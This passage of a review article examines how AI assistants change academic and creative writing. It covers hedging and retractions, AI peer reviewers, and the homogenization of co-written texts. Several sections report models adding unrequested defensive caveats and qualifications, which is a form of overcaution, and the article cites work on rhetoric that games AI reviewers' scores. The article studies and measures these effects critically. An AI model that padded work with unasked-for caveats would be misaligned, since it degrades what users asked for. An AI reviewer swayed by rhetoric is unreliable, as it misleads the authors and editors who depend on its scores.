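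Three rounds of polishing, by contrast, left the rate of ungrounded qualifications near that of the originals.

### Many of the retractions were right

A model improves a paper when it withdraws an exaggerated claim. To find out how often this happened, two PhD students read the full papers and judged 58 claims from GPT-6-astra's revisions to address a reviewer's likely concerns. The sample contained all 46 claims that DeepSeek had marked as retracted, plus 12 that GPT-6-astra had kept or softened.

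The students agreed that the revisions had changed 48 of the claims. Both judged 28 of these changes warranted and 10 unnecessary. They agreed that 18 changes were outright retractions, and both judged 13 of these warranted and only one unnecessary. None of the 18 withdrew a claim that both students thought the paper supported. Eight withdrew overstated or contradicted claims, and another eight withdrew explanations of results, often ones the paper had not tested.

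They also agreed that retracting the ALTI explanation was warranted, because the paper had never separated sentence length from other differences between the datasets. GPT-6-astra was right about this without having seen the rest of the paper. Authors often state untested explanations as fact, so doubting such explanations is probably sensible even without the evidence.

That strategy can also fail. One paper said that plain-language summaries in the journal *eLife* simplified their articles more than other summaries did, and readability scores elsewhere in the paper confirmed this. GPT-6-astra replaced the claim with the statement that "authorship and length alone do not establish the degree of simplification".

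The check included few softened claims, so it provides less evidence about softening, which was much more common than retraction. It also casts doubt on the exact retraction rates. DeepSeek had marked 46 of the 58 claims as retracted, but at least one student agreed in only 28 cases. But two other models that tracked a sample of revisions from the main experiment found more retractions than DeepSeek had. All three models found the most retractions in GPT-6-astra's revisions, so the ranking is more reliable than the percentages.

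The students judged the added qualifications less favorably than the retractions. They reviewed 60 qualifications, 36 from GPT-6-astra and 12 each from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5. Both students called 36 of the 60 redundant, meaning not wrong but uninformative to a careful reader, often because the authors had already limited the claim. They agreed that 16 were warranted and three were wrong.

These judgments come from two people who read computer science papers, and other fields may have the opposite problem. *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (2026) compared AI drafts of medical notes with the versions clinicians approved. In the passages they replaced, clinicians removed 6,990 hedges and added 10,381, which suggests that the drafts often sounded more certain than the clinicians were.

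### AI reviewers disagree about caution

Liao and colleagues next had two models, Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, review the revised paragraphs and score them from 1 to 10. Versions that addressed a reviewer's likely concerns scored higher than polished versions by the same model. The average gain in overall score ranged from 0.69 points for Claude Opus 5.5's paragraphs to 1.29 for GPT-5.5's.

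The versions differed in more than their caveats, so the researchers had Grok 4.7 delete only the ungrounded qualifications from 144 of the revisions. The overall score fell by an average of 0.82 points. The score for soundness, which measured whether the claims matched the evidence in the paragraph, fell by 1.12. The reviewers criticised GPT-6-astra's paragraphs for excessive caution about five times as often as the polished versions, but even when they did so, they gave the cautious paragraphs higher scores on average.

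Some of the drop in the overall score may be due to the text being shorter rather than less cautious. The score fell by 0.41 points in the third of cases where Grok removed the smallest share of the words, and by 1.24 points in the third where it removed the largest. Deleting a similar amount of other material for comparison would have shown how much length mattered. The reviewers also saw only one paragraph at a time, so they could not tell whether a caveat repeated something elsewhere in the paper.

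Studies of whole papers suggest the opposite. In *Style over Substance?*, Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5 rewrite 504 conference submissions in a confident style and a hesitant one while keeping the scientific content the same. All six AI reviewers favoured the confident versions. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, scored the confident version higher for 40% of papers, the hesitant version higher for 6%, and the two equally for the rest. It gave only the confident version a score high enough for acceptance for 21.0% of papers, and only the hesitant version for 2.8%.

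The researchers then added hedges to the confident versions without changing the rest of the text. Scores from all three reviewer models they tested fell. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?*, also found that more cautious claims and a narrower scope lowered the average score of whole papers.

The type of hedge may explain the conflict. The hesitant papers contained 13.6 hedges per 1,000 words, about nine times as many as the originals. Many were phrases such as "appears to" and "attempt to" that give a reviewer no new information. The qualifications GPT-6-astra added often describe a specific gap between the evidence and a claim, so they may address an objection the reviewer would otherwise raise. The studies also differed in the length of the text and the instructions to reviewers, and none compared the two types of hedge directly.

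Some peer reviewers already use AI, so if AI reviewers do reward this second type, authors who revise with AI will have a reason to keep caveats that readers don't need. But the evidence doesn't show that AI reviewers generally prefer cautious writing.

### Human readers found the cautious versions harder

Four senior PhD students in computer science read GPT-6-astra's revisions of 20 paragraphs. Each read ten paragraphs in the polished version and ten in the version that addressed a reviewer's likely concerns, without knowing where the texts came from.

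| Average rating | Polished | Addressing a reviewer's concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Ease of reading (1–7) | 5.75 | 5.05 |
| Effort needed (1–7) | 2.55 | 3.60 |
| Ease of identifying the main claim (1–7) | 6.10 | 5.78 |
| How certain the authors seem (1–5) | 4.35 | 3.38 |

The AI reviewers had rated GPT-6-astra's cautious versions as clearer than its polished ones, so people and models disagreed about this kind of text. The students still answered every comprehension question correctly for both versions. The caveats seem to have made the text harder to read without reducing the students' understanding, although the questions may have been too easy to reveal a small loss.

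Röttger and colleagues found the reverse with political paragraphs, but they compared AI text with the writers' own text. These students compared two AI revisions and never rated the original paragraphs. The experiment therefore shows that one request makes authors sound less certain than the other request does, but it doesn't show whether either makes them sound less certain than they did before using AI. Sounding less certain may also be fair when the original claim was overstated.

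Only four people read the revisions, so the results may not hold for other readers. The researchers also did not test versions with only the qualifications removed, so other differences between the revisions could have made the cautious ones harder to read.

### Keeping objections away from the writer

Chang (2026), in *A Harness Reducing over-Defensive Writing in Agents by Isolating Objections*, argues that telling a model not to be defensive can fail because the model has already thought of the objections and still answers them in different words. In one test, Chang gave the writing model a list of possible objections with the probability that a reader would raise each, and told it to ignore the unlikely ones. The model still wrote about an objection with a probability of only 10%.

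Chang's alternative divides the work between three separate instances of a model:

1. A reviewer reads the draft and lists specific questions about it.
2. A filter estimates how likely an ordinary, knowledgeable reader is to misunderstand or challenge each point. It passes on only those above a threshold, normally 50%, and rewords them as things to explain.
3. A writer receives the draft and the approved points, but never sees the rejected objections.

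A second list of likely follow-up questions can go into an optional section on future work, which the user can delete.

Chang tested the method by having GPT-6.1 Sol expand 25 short business drafts into reports of about 500 words. One draft set a target of cutting processing time from 14 days to five. When the model expanded it directly, it added that delivering the technology would not alone show that the project had met its objectives, though nobody had claimed it would. Another model counted such additions and checked how many of the drafts' 509 claims were still in the reports.

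| Method | Defensive additions | Original claims kept |
|---|---|---|
| Direct expansion | 59 | 80.4% |
| "Avoid defensive writing" | 7 | 78.2% |
| Three separate instances | 2 | 93.1% |
| Told to ignore doubts and claims not in the draft | 1 | 95.7% |

The three-part method cut defensive additions by 97%. The simple ban also removed most of them, but the assessor found 51 unsupported facts in the reports produced with the ban and none in those produced with the three-part method.

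A single-sentence instruction worked about as well as the whole system. When Chang told the writer that it did not need to consider doubts or claims missing from the original draft, the writer made one defensive addition and kept slightly more of the original claims. Limiting the content may therefore matter more than separating the reviewer from the writer, and anyone can add such a limit to a request.

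The results come from one writing model and one AI assessor, without human ratings, and the task was to expand business drafts, not revise research papers. The single sentence could also do harm in a research paper, because a model that ignores every doubt the draft doesn't raise would have kept the untested ALTI explanation and other claims that the two PhD students thought it was right to change. The filter could let such a doubt through, but only if it correctly predicts that a reader would raise it.

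## Experiments on whether co-written texts become more alike

An assistant could improve every letter on a newspaper's letters page and still make the page duller by making the letters more alike. Abdulhai and colleagues found that when models revised students' essays about cars, the essays moved in roughly the same direction. But those models worked alone, and people who write with an assistant can reject its text. Several experiments have therefore compared texts that different people wrote on the same topic, some with a model's help and some without.

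### A base model and a preference-trained model

In *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?*, Padmakumar and He (2023) tested a base model and a preference-trained model as writing assistants for the same essay topics. They hired 38 Americans with writing or copyediting experience through the freelancing site Upwork to write 300 argumentative essays of around 300 words or a little more. The ten topics came from a *New York Times* series for students and included whether colleges should pay their athletes and what students most need to learn in school.

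On each topic, ten people wrote alone, ten wrote with the base model GPT-3, and ten wrote with InstructGPT, which OpenAI had tuned on human feedback. Each writer worked in all three conditions, in random order and on a different topic each time, so the results can't be due to one condition having more original writers.

Writers could press the Tab key to see five continuations, which they could accept, edit or reject. They had to request suggestions at least five times per essay but didn't have to accept any. With either model, they made about nine requests per essay and accepted a suggestion about 70% of the time. GPT-3 supplied 36% of the characters in the finished essays and InstructGPT 32%, so heavier use of InstructGPT can't explain the results either.

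### The homogenization score

Padmakumar and He scored each essay by its average similarity to the other essays on its topic:

hom(*d* | *t*) = (1 / (|*D*ₜ| − 1)) × Σ sim(*d*, *d*′).

Here *D*ₜ is the set of essays on topic *t*, |*D*ₜ| is the number of essays in it, and the sum covers every essay *d*′ in the set except *d*. The score for a condition is the average score of its essays.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Cal each write a letter about Mill Road. The similarity is 0.30 between Ana's and Ben's letters, 0.10 between Ana's and Cal's, and 0.20 between Ben's and Cal's. Each letter's score is its average similarity to the other two, so Ana's letter scores (0.30 + 0.10) / 2 = 0.20, Ben's scores 0.25 and Cal's 0.15. The average score is 0.20. If Ben and Cal then accept the same suggested sentence and the similarity of their letters rises to 0.32, Ben's score rises to 0.31 and Cal's to 0.21. Ana's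 score stays the same, and the average rises to 0.24.

The researchers measured similarity in two ways. Rouge-L finds the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order, even with other words in between, and compares its length with the lengths of the texts. BertScore compares embeddings of the words, so "kids" and "children" can count as a near match. They applied both measures to the full essays and to lists of key points that GPT-3.5 had extracted, about seven per essay.

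| Average similarity | Alone | With GPT-3 | With InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key points, Rouge-L | 0.1536 | 0.1578 | 0.1660 |
| Key points, BertScore | 0.6305 | 0.6284 | 0.6437 |
| Full essays, Rouge-L | 0.1498 | 0.1523 | 0.1621 |
| Full essays, BertScore | 0.6044 | 0.6130 | 0.6318 |

Essays written with InstructGPT were significantly more alike than the others on all four measures, while those written with GPT-3 did not differ significantly from the unaided ones. But the differences are small. On the first measure, InstructGPT raised similarity by 0.0124, or about 8%, which a reader of two essays would be unlikely to notice.

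The researchers grouped near-duplicate key points and counted how many distinct points remained. At one similarity threshold for treating points as duplicates, 94% of key points were distinct when people wrote alone, 93% when they wrote with GPT-3 and 88% with InstructGPT.

The count of distinct ideas is also better statistical evidence. The significance tests on the scores treat each essay's score as independent, but every pair's similarity counts towards two essays' scores, as Ben's and Cal's did, so the p-values are probably too low. For the count, the researchers avoided this problem by shuffling essays between conditions at random to see how often chance alone would produce such a gap. The essays written with InstructGPT still had significantly fewer distinct ideas than either of the other sets.

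The effect varied by topic. When key points were compared with Rouge-L, the gap between essays written with InstructGPT and unaided essays was significant on five of the ten topics. (The paper marks a sixth as significant, but its p-value is 0.17.) With only ten essays per condition on each topic, some of this variation is probably due to chance.

### The added similarity came from the model's text

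The software had recorded every keystroke, so Padmakumar and He could separate the text writers typed from the text they accepted from the model. They matched each key point to the closest sentence in the essay and credited it to the writer or the model, whichever had supplied most of that sentence. The key points from InstructGPT were more alike than those from GPT-3. The writers' own key points were about equally alike whichever model they used.

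Phrasing followed the same pattern. In the text they typed themselves, people repeated five-word phrases about as often with a model as without one, but InstructGPT's text contained more repetition. "Keep up with the news" appeared 14 times in the essays written with InstructGPT and six times in the unaided ones. Many of the repeated phrases, such as "selfish to pursue risky sports", came from the essay question. Some of the added similarity therefore comes from InstructGPT restating the question, which does readers little harm.

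Padmakumar and He conclude that having an assistant did not change people's own wording or arguments. Their evidence is good for wording but weaker for arguments, because they compared the writers' own key points only between the two models, not with the unaided essays. That comparison would miss any influence that both models had to the same degree. Bhat and colleagues found signs of such an influence, since people who saw a suggestion on a topic were more likely to mention that topic in words they typed themselves. But their slanted assistant showed suggestions whenever people paused, whereas Padmakumar and He's writers asked for suggestions when they wanted them.

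### What else differed between the two models

InstructGPT also offered people less varied suggestions. The five continuations it showed at a time had an average Rouge-L similarity of 0.20, compared with 0.11 for GPT-3. This fits the idea that preference training makes a model's writing less varied.

However, the two models differed in more than preference training. The base model, davinci, was OpenAI's original GPT-3. The other, text-davinci-003, belonged to a later series that OpenAI had pretrained on newer text and much more computer code. OpenAI had also trained it to follow instructions using examples of good answers. Any of these differences could have made its suggestions more alike, so the experiment shows that one assistant homogenized essays more than the other, but not which training step was responsible. A cleaner test would give writers the same base model before and after each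 step.

### Newer assistants

Kumar, Vincentius and colleagues (*Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance*, 2026) tested more recent models with questions from the same newspaper series. They analysed essays by 247 people, who each wrote one argumentative and one creative piece, taking about five minutes for each. Some wrote alone, some had help from either GPT-5.2 or Claude Opus 4.6, and others had both, in different roles. For argumentative essays, for example, one model raised counterarguments while the other checked logic and evidence.

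The average similarity between key points was 0.735 for people writing alone and 0.748 for those with one assistant, a small but statistically significant difference (*p* = 0.033). These assistants gave comments of at most 50 words and were supposed to offer suggestions rather than solutions. An assistant may therefore make people's ideas more alike even without supplying long passages for them to accept.

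With two assistants, the similarity was 0.737, almost the same as with none. Kumar and colleagues conclude that the pair preserved more diversity than a single assistant did, but the difference between one and two was not quite significant (*p* = 0.065). The experiment changed both the number of assistants and their roles at once, so it can't show which might help. People with two assistants more often felt overwhelmed or confused.

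A larger share of AI text did not make essays detectably more alike in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026). Contractor and Reyes gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay of about 500 words. A detector flagged about 29% of the text as AI-generated among students who could use AI, compared with about 7% among those who could not. With AI access, the average similarity between essays rose by only 0.003 from a base of 0.788, a difference that chance could easily produce.

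The students' essays may have had little room to become more alike because everyone on a topic had the same introductory reading. Many students also used ChatGPT to explain concepts and then wrote the essay themselves. Contractor and Reyes suggest instead that their open-ended questions allowed many valid answers. That seems less likely, because the newspaper's questions were at least as open and essays on those did become more alike.

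### Better stories that resemble each other

Variety matters more in fiction, where an assistant's help can make individual stories more creative but the collection less varied. In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults. One group worked alone, a second could ask GPT-4 for one three-sentence story idea, and a third could ask for up to five. Most people who could ask for ideas did.

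Another 600 people then rated the stories without knowing that some writers had access to AI. Stories by writers who could get one AI idea scored 5.4% higher for novelty than unaided stories and 3.7% higher for usefulness, meaning how suitable the story was for its audience and for publication. When writers could get up to five ideas, the gains were 8.1% and 9.0%.

The gains were largest for people who had scored lowest on a separate creativity test, which asked them to list ten words as different from each other as possible. When these writers could ask for up to five ideas, raters judged their stories to be up to 26.6% better written. Writers who had scored highest on the test gained almost nothing.

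The researchers also compared the embedding of each story with the average embedding of the others in its group. On a scale from 0 to 100, access to one idea raised this similarity by 0.87 points and access to five raised it by 0.72, so stories written with five ideas were not clearly more varied than those written with one. The unaided stories covered a range of only 8.1 points, which makes each increase about a tenth of the gap between the most and least typical unaided stories.

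Writers who received a story idea from GPT-4 stayed close to it. Their stories were about 5% more similar to that idea than unaided stories were to a randomly chosen GPT-4 idea on the same topic. This would make the stories more alike only if the ideas were also similar to one another, which they probably were.

Doshi and Hauser compare the result to a social dilemma. Each writer gets a better story by asking AI for ideas, but people who read many of the stories get less variety. An individual writer has little reason to worry about this unless standing out matters, as in a competition.

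### Indian and American writers

If an assistant draws people towards a common style, some writers will have to change more than others. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, compared 60 Indians and 58 Americans who had each lived in only one country. Participants wrote in English about their favourite food, public figure and festival or holiday, then wrote an email asking their boss for two weeks' leave. Sixty-five of them, chosen at random, saw suggestions of up to ten words from GPT-4o as they typed.

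The researchers did not set up GPT-4o to favor any culture, but its suggestions often suited a Western writer. The first food it suggested to Indians was always pizza or sushi, and the first festival was always Christmas. It switched to Indian suggestions once the writer had typed something Indian.

The average similarity between an Indian's essay and an American's on the same topic was 0.48 without AI and 0.54 with it (*d* = 0.44). Essays by people from the same country also became more alike, but by less (*d* = 0.26 for Indians and 0.33 for Americans). The effect sizes are a better guide than the paper's very low p-values, which are misleading because the tests treat thousands of pairs of essays as independent observations although only 118 people wrote them.

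Agarwal and colleagues compared AI-assisted essays from each country with unaided essays from the other to see which group's writing had changed more. AI brought Indians' essays closer to Americans' unaided writing (*d* = 0.22) more than it brought Americans' essays closer to Indians' (*d* = 0.12). This suggests a pull towards American style, but the Indians also took more of their text from the AI (53% compared with 42%), so their essays might have moved further even if the suggestions had favoured neither country.

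The emails are stronger evidence, because they gave people little reason to mention food or festivals. The researchers trained a simple program to predict a writer's country from the embedding of the text. It was right for 82.9% of unaided emails but only 60% of assisted ones. Guessing "Indian" every time would have been right for 55% of the assisted emails, so most of the detectable difference had disappeared. Better grammar can't be the whole explanation, since AI reduced errors by similar amounts in both countries.

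Most Indian participants kept their own choice of subject. Three of the 24 who wrote alone chose Christmas as their favourite festival, as did five of the 36 who wrote with AI, which is almost the same share. Only three people chose sushi, all of them writing with AI, but that is too few to prove much. The way people described Indian things changed more clearly. One person writing alone about Diwali mentioned worshipping the goddess Laxmi with family. An essay written with AI said that Diwali was a time for "family gatherings and joyous celebrations", which could describe almost any festival. But the researchers chose these examples and did not count how often such details disappeared.

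### How large the effect is across studies

*Does generative AI make us think alike?* (de Rooij and Biskjaer, 2026) gives the best estimate of the overall effect. This meta-analysis combined 61 effect sizes from 19 studies of people creating things with and without AI. Because many studies contributed several effect sizes, the analysis did not treat results from the same study as independent. It found a small rise in similarity, which a conference version, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), reports as *d* = 0.334. If similarity scores follow a bell curve, the average text created with AI is more similar to the others in its group than about 63% of unaided texts are to theirs.

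*Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform* (Dolan, 2026) explains that the researchers divided the studies into idea generation, divergent thinking, writing and visual art. The effect was strongest in idea generation, where people had to solve a specific problem, such as improving public transport. It was weaker in divergent thinking, where they might list unusual uses for a paperclip. A defined problem has fewer plausible solutions, so people who ask a model for help are more likely to get the same ones. By this reasoning, suggestions for making Mill Road safer would become more alike than stories set there.

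An earlier meta-analysis, *Generative AI and Creativity* (Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025), found an effect more than twice as large. It estimated that working with AI reduced the diversity of people's ideas by *g* = 0.863, where *g* is a version of *d* corrected for small samples.

Several things help to explain the gap. The earlier estimate rests on only six effect sizes from four studies, which differed far more than chance would predict. Removing one influential outlier lowers the estimate to 0.656. At least one of the four studies also seems a poor fit, since its title and list of 60 models suggest that it compared people's stories with stories that models wrote alone. Stories written by models alone should be more alike than ones that people helped to write. The later meta-analysis could draw on nine more months of research and included more kinds of task, some of which showed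 weaker effects.

Differences in method can also change *d* even when the texts stay the same. Suppose AI raises average similarity by 0.02. If scores typically vary by 0.10, *d* is 0.2, but if they vary by only 0.02, *d* is 1. Scores vary less when researchers compare each text with the average of a group, as Doshi and Hauser did, than when they compare texts in pairs, as Agarwal and colleagues did. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) compared ideas from people with ideas from AI in five datasets and found values of *d* from 0.38 to 5.54.

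The later estimate is more reliable because it is based on many more results, but neither figure is specific to writing. Both also average over very different ways of using AI.

### Whether the similarity lasts

In some of the studies that de Rooij and Biskjaer collected, people did a new creative task after they had stopped using AI. Their work was still more alike than that of people who had never used it. The researchers compare this to fixation, in which seeing an example limits the ideas a person has afterwards. But they told Dolan that the evidence was preliminary, since only a few studies had tested it.

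Contractor and Reyes brought their students back after about a week to write another essay on the same topic without AI. The essays by students who had used AI the first time were no more alike than those by the other students. This is weak evidence against a lasting effect, because AI had not made the first essays more alike either. A better test would use a task on which AI does make texts more alike, then follow the same people through months of ordinary use.

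### Similarity of style, ideas and opinion

These experiments measured different kinds of similarity, and none of them measured whether people's opinions became more alike.

| Study | What it compared | Kind of similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Padmakumar and He | Repeated phrases | Style |
| Padmakumar and He | Key points | Mostly ideas |
| Kumar and colleagues | Key points | Mostly ideas |
| Doshi and Hauser | Embeddings of whole stories | Ideas and style together |
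| Agarwal and colleagues | Embeddings of whole essays and emails | Ideas and style together |
| Contractor and Reyes | Whole essays | Ideas and style together |

Even the comparison of key points partly measures wording rather than ideas, because Rouge-L counts shared words. Two lists that make the same point in different words will score low.

*The Creative Link Between Words and Ideas is Weakening* (Moon, Kushlev and colleagues) reports three controlled experiments in which AI made people's word choice more varied but their ideas more alike. People who judged essays tended to see varied vocabulary as a sign of creativity, which may explain why readers can admire individual AI-assisted texts without noticing what they have in common. The Indian writers also each used a wider vocabulary with AI, while their essays became more like everyone else's.

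These measures could easily misjudge whether writers' opinions have become more alike. Adding "not" to a sentence reverses its stance but hardly lowers its Rouge-L similarity to the original, and embeddings have the same weakness. A group of writers could therefore become more divided in opinion while its homogenization score rose. Conversely, two letters in favor of closing Mill Road, one for the sake of children and one because of the noise, might share hardly any words.

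The experiments with slanted assistants show that an assistant can move many people towards one side, but the assistants in these studies were not deliberately slanted. Padmakumar and He released all 300 of their essays, so anyone could count how many writers in each condition thought colleges should pay their athletes. But with ten essays per condition on that question, the count would reveal only a very large shift.

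## Changes in published writing since ChatGPT

In experiments, assistants make texts slightly more alike, so published writing should have become more uniform as people adopted them. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026) tests this prediction in three studies of more than 880,000 texts from seven datasets. The studies examine how writing has changed over time, what models change when they rewrite older texts, and how much a rewritten text still reveals about its author.

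### Measuring variation over time

For the first study, the researchers collected 318,490 short stories from a Reddit forum, 379,583 articles from the American local news network Patch, and 80,238 computer science abstracts from the preprint server arXiv. All three collections begin in January 2018. The stories and abstracts run to November 2024, but the news articles stop in November 2023, only a year after ChatGPT's release.

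They scored each text on five measures of complexity. One was the average distance between grammatically linked words. The other four described vocabulary: how likely two randomly chosen words are to be the same, how unpredictable the word choice is, what share of the words are distinct, and how many appear only once. For each month, they calculated the variance of each measure across the texts, then averaged the five.

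This measures only a narrow kind of homogenization. The scores don't reflect stance, so an angry letter about Mill Road and a cheerful one could be rated equally complex. Most of the vocabulary measures also depend on length, because longer texts repeat more words, so variance could fall just because texts had become more similar in length.

### A sudden drop or a steeper decline

To separate an immediate effect of ChatGPT from a gradual one, the researchers fitted this model to the monthly figures:

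variance = *a* + *b*₁ × Time + *b*₂ × ONSET + *b*₃ × POST + error.

Time increases throughout the period, so *b*₁ is the trend before the release of ChatGPT. ONSET switches from 0 to 1 at the release, so *b*₂ is any sudden change at that point. POST is the time since the release, so *b*₃ is the change in the trend. Suppose the variance among a newspaper's letters had been falling by 1 point a month. If it dropped by 10 points at the release and then fell by 3 points a month, *b*₂ would be −10 and *b*₃ would be −2.

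| Source | Existing trend (*b*₁) | Sudden jump (*b*₂) | Change in trend (*b*₃) |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv abstracts | −0.0008 | −0.04 (not significant) | −0.0014 |
| Patch articles | +0.0003 | −1.41 | −0.0022 |
| Reddit stories | −0.0002 (not significant) | +0.42 (not significant) | −0.0021 |

Scimex's *Chatbots are making our writing more similar* (2026), written for journalists, reports that the researchers found an "immediate shock", and the paper's discussion uses similar words. But only Patch had a significant sudden drop. It would be surprising if ChatGPT had caused such a fast drop, because few local reporters could have changed how they write within weeks. A change in Patch's publishing practices could explain it more easily, though that is a guess.

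The gradual effect has better support, since the trend turned downwards or became steeper in all three sources, though the evidence is weakest for Patch (*p* = 0.049). Abstracts were already growing more uniform before ChatGPT, and did so nearly three times as fast afterwards. Whatever made them more uniform before ChatGPT may also have contributed to the later change.

The researchers then checked whether the decline followed AI use. They estimated the monthly share of AI text with Binoculars, a detector that flags text that is unusually easy for a language model to predict. They used a Granger test to check whether past AI shares helped to predict variance beyond what past variance could predict. They did for the abstracts (*p* = 0.036) and the Reddit stories (*p* = 0.002), but not for Patch (*p* = 0.114), the only source with a sudden drop.

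The Reddit result is less reliable than its p-value indicates. The test used the previous 20 months of both series, so it had to estimate 41 coefficients from 62 monthly observations. Only two years of the data came after ChatGPT's release. Sourati and colleagues suggest that the long lag reflects slow adoption among Reddit users, but slow adoption would delay the rise in AI text, not the effect of that text on variance.

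### Rewriting texts from before ChatGPT

Sourati and colleagues next had GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and Gemini Pro rewrite 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 arXiv abstracts from before ChatGPT. They used ordinary requests, such as to rephrase the text, improve its grammar or make it clearer. They report that rewriting cut the variance in complexity by 21–50%.

Rewriting usually narrows the range of complexity, but the result depends on the model, the request and the kind of text. The variance fell most when Llama 3 rephrased the stories, from 0.0091 to 0.0045, but Gemini's rephrasing of the stories made no significant difference. When Llama 3 corrected the syntax and grammar of the abstracts, the variance rose from 0.0090 to 0.0111.

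These figures also give a rough idea of how much published writing should have changed. If people have a model rewrite a share *p* of texts, the variance of the whole collection is

*V* = *pV*ₐ + (1 − *p*)*V*ₕ + *p*(1 − *p*)*D*²,

where *V*ₐ is the variance of the rewritten texts, *V*ₕ is the variance of the others, and *D* is the difference between the two groups' averages. GPT-3.5's rephrasing reduced the variance of abstracts from 0.0090 to 0.0070. If authors had a model rephrase a tenth of all abstracts, the overall variance would fall to 0.0088, a change of only 2%. If rephrasing also raised average complexity by 0.05, about half a standard deviation, the last term would add back 0.0002 and cancel the fall.

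Average complexity rose after ChatGPT's release. Light use of AI might therefore leave the variance unchanged or increase it, so a large decline suggests either widespread use or another cause.

### Whether rewriting preserves meaning

Sourati and colleagues concluded that the models kept the core meaning of the texts, but Abdulhai and colleagues found that models revising students' essays sometimes changed what the essays argued. The findings conflict partly because the two teams measured meaning differently.

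Sourati and colleagues compared the embeddings of each text before and after rewriting, and 87% of the similarity scores were above 0.95. Abdulhai and colleagues asked whether a model moved an essay further than the student's own revision did, and in which direction. A model's revision could score 0.95 against the first draft and still move the essay several times as far as the writer's own revision would have.

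A score of 0.95 also indicates less similarity than it seems to, because the embedding model, OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002, tends to give even unrelated texts scores of about 0.7. It would help to know how two different stories score, or an essay and a version that reaches the opposite conclusion, but Sourati and colleagues considered a control group unnecessary because each text served as its own baseline.

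Four of the researchers also read 20 pairs of Reddit texts and rated their similarity at an average of 2.97 out of 3. These ratings are more direct evidence, but the texts are stories, which have no thesis for a model to reverse. In one, a captive struggles against the straps that hold them to a chair. Every rewrite keeps the captive tied up, but much of the original voice disappears. In the academic version, for example, the struggle becomes "attempted movement".

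The two studies also gave the models different instructions. Sourati and colleagues mostly asked for changes of style, and some of their prompts told the model to preserve the meaning. The models that revised the students' essays usually also had to address an expert's comments on the argument. Rephrasing may keep most of what a text says, while a request to improve an argument gives the model more room to change the content. That would fit both results, but neither team's embeddings reliably show whether a text kept its stance.

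### What a rewritten text reveals about its author

For the second study, Sourati and colleagues used writing by people whose characteristics were already known. It included speeches by 710 members of the US Congress, essays by 2,348 students who had taken a personality test, and Facebook posts by 2,691 people who had answered questions about their moral values. A smaller set of essays came from 57 people who had completed an empathy questionnaire.

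The researchers trained programs to infer these characteristics from the original texts, then tested them on the rewritten versions. They measured accuracy with the F1 score, which combines the share of a program's guesses about a group that are right with the share of the group's members it finds. A perfect score is 1. The last column of the table compares the drop in score with how far the program originally beat random guessing.

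| Characteristic | Random guessing | Original texts | Rewritten texts | Advantage over guessing lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age group | 0.244 | 0.351 | 0.260 | 85% |
| Moral values | 0.521 | 0.640 | 0.578 | 52% |
| Empathy | 0.541 | 0.657 | 0.603 | 47% |
| Political party | 0.490 | 0.664 | 0.591 | 42% |
| Personality | 0.514 | 0.658 | 0.602 | 39% |
| Gender | 0.495 | 0.694 | 0.623 | 36% |

The average fall was about six percentage points, which is large for programs that had not been very accurate to begin with. Rewriting removed more than a third of their advantage for every characteristic, and nearly all of it for age.

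The information may still be in the texts, since the programs had learned only from unassisted writing and one trained on rewritten texts might find cues that they missed. But the losses show that existing tools become less reliable when people write with AI. That could hinder a psychologist looking for signs of depression in someone's language, though it could also protect people from employers who want to guess their age.

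The errors also followed a pattern. Rewritten texts more often looked like the work of older, male or Democratic authors, and of people with stronger moral concerns but less empathy. The shift towards Democrats was especially large (*d* = 1.35), but it doesn't show that the speeches' political positions changed, because the program predicted party from language and did not assess what the speaker was arguing. The speeches also date from the 1870s to the 2010s, so simply modernizing an old speech might change which party it resembled.

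In the third study, the researchers checked whether known links between people's word use and their characteristics survived rewriting. The correlation between neuroticism and the use of negative emotion words was similar before (0.190) and after (0.199). The difference between men's and women's use of these words shrank from *d* = 0.25 to 0.09.

Some of the other reported losses are much less convincing. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the journal's press release, lists two among the links that models weakened: pronouns with extraversion, and friend-related words with loyalty. The first correlation fell only from 0.064 to 0.055, and the second from 0.075 to 0.060. Both lost statistical significance in the paper, but such small changes are poor evidence that rewriting had any effect. With more than 3,600 texts, a correlation of 0.060 would normally still be significant.

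### Peer reviews written with AI

Researchers can use peer reviews to study judgments as well as style, because reviewers score papers and explain their scores. In Emi (2025), *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated*, the AI-detection company Pangram analysed reviews for the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference. Its detector classed 15,899 reviews, or 21%, as fully AI-generated and detected some AI use in more than half.

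Abdulhai and colleagues selected about 9,000 papers that each had one review the detector classed as entirely human and one it classed as entirely AI-generated. Using reviews of the same papers keeps differences between papers from skewing the comparison between AI and human reviews. It does not remove differences between reviewers, since people who hand a review to a chatbot may be busier, more lenient or less expert than those who write their own.

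The pairing is also in some doubt. According to one chart's caption, the researchers chose the reviews because they were about language models. In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) used Pangram's labels for the same conference and found only 8,015 papers with at least one human and one AI review. Either the 9,000 is a rough figure or the two teams defined the groups differently.

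Abdulhai and colleagues write in their abstract that AI reviews gave scores "a full point higher" on average than human reviews. Their results section gives averages of 4.43 for AI reviews and 4.13 for human ones, on a scale that goes up to 10. The AI average is only 0.30 points, or about 7%, higher than the human average, although the paper rounds this up to 10%.

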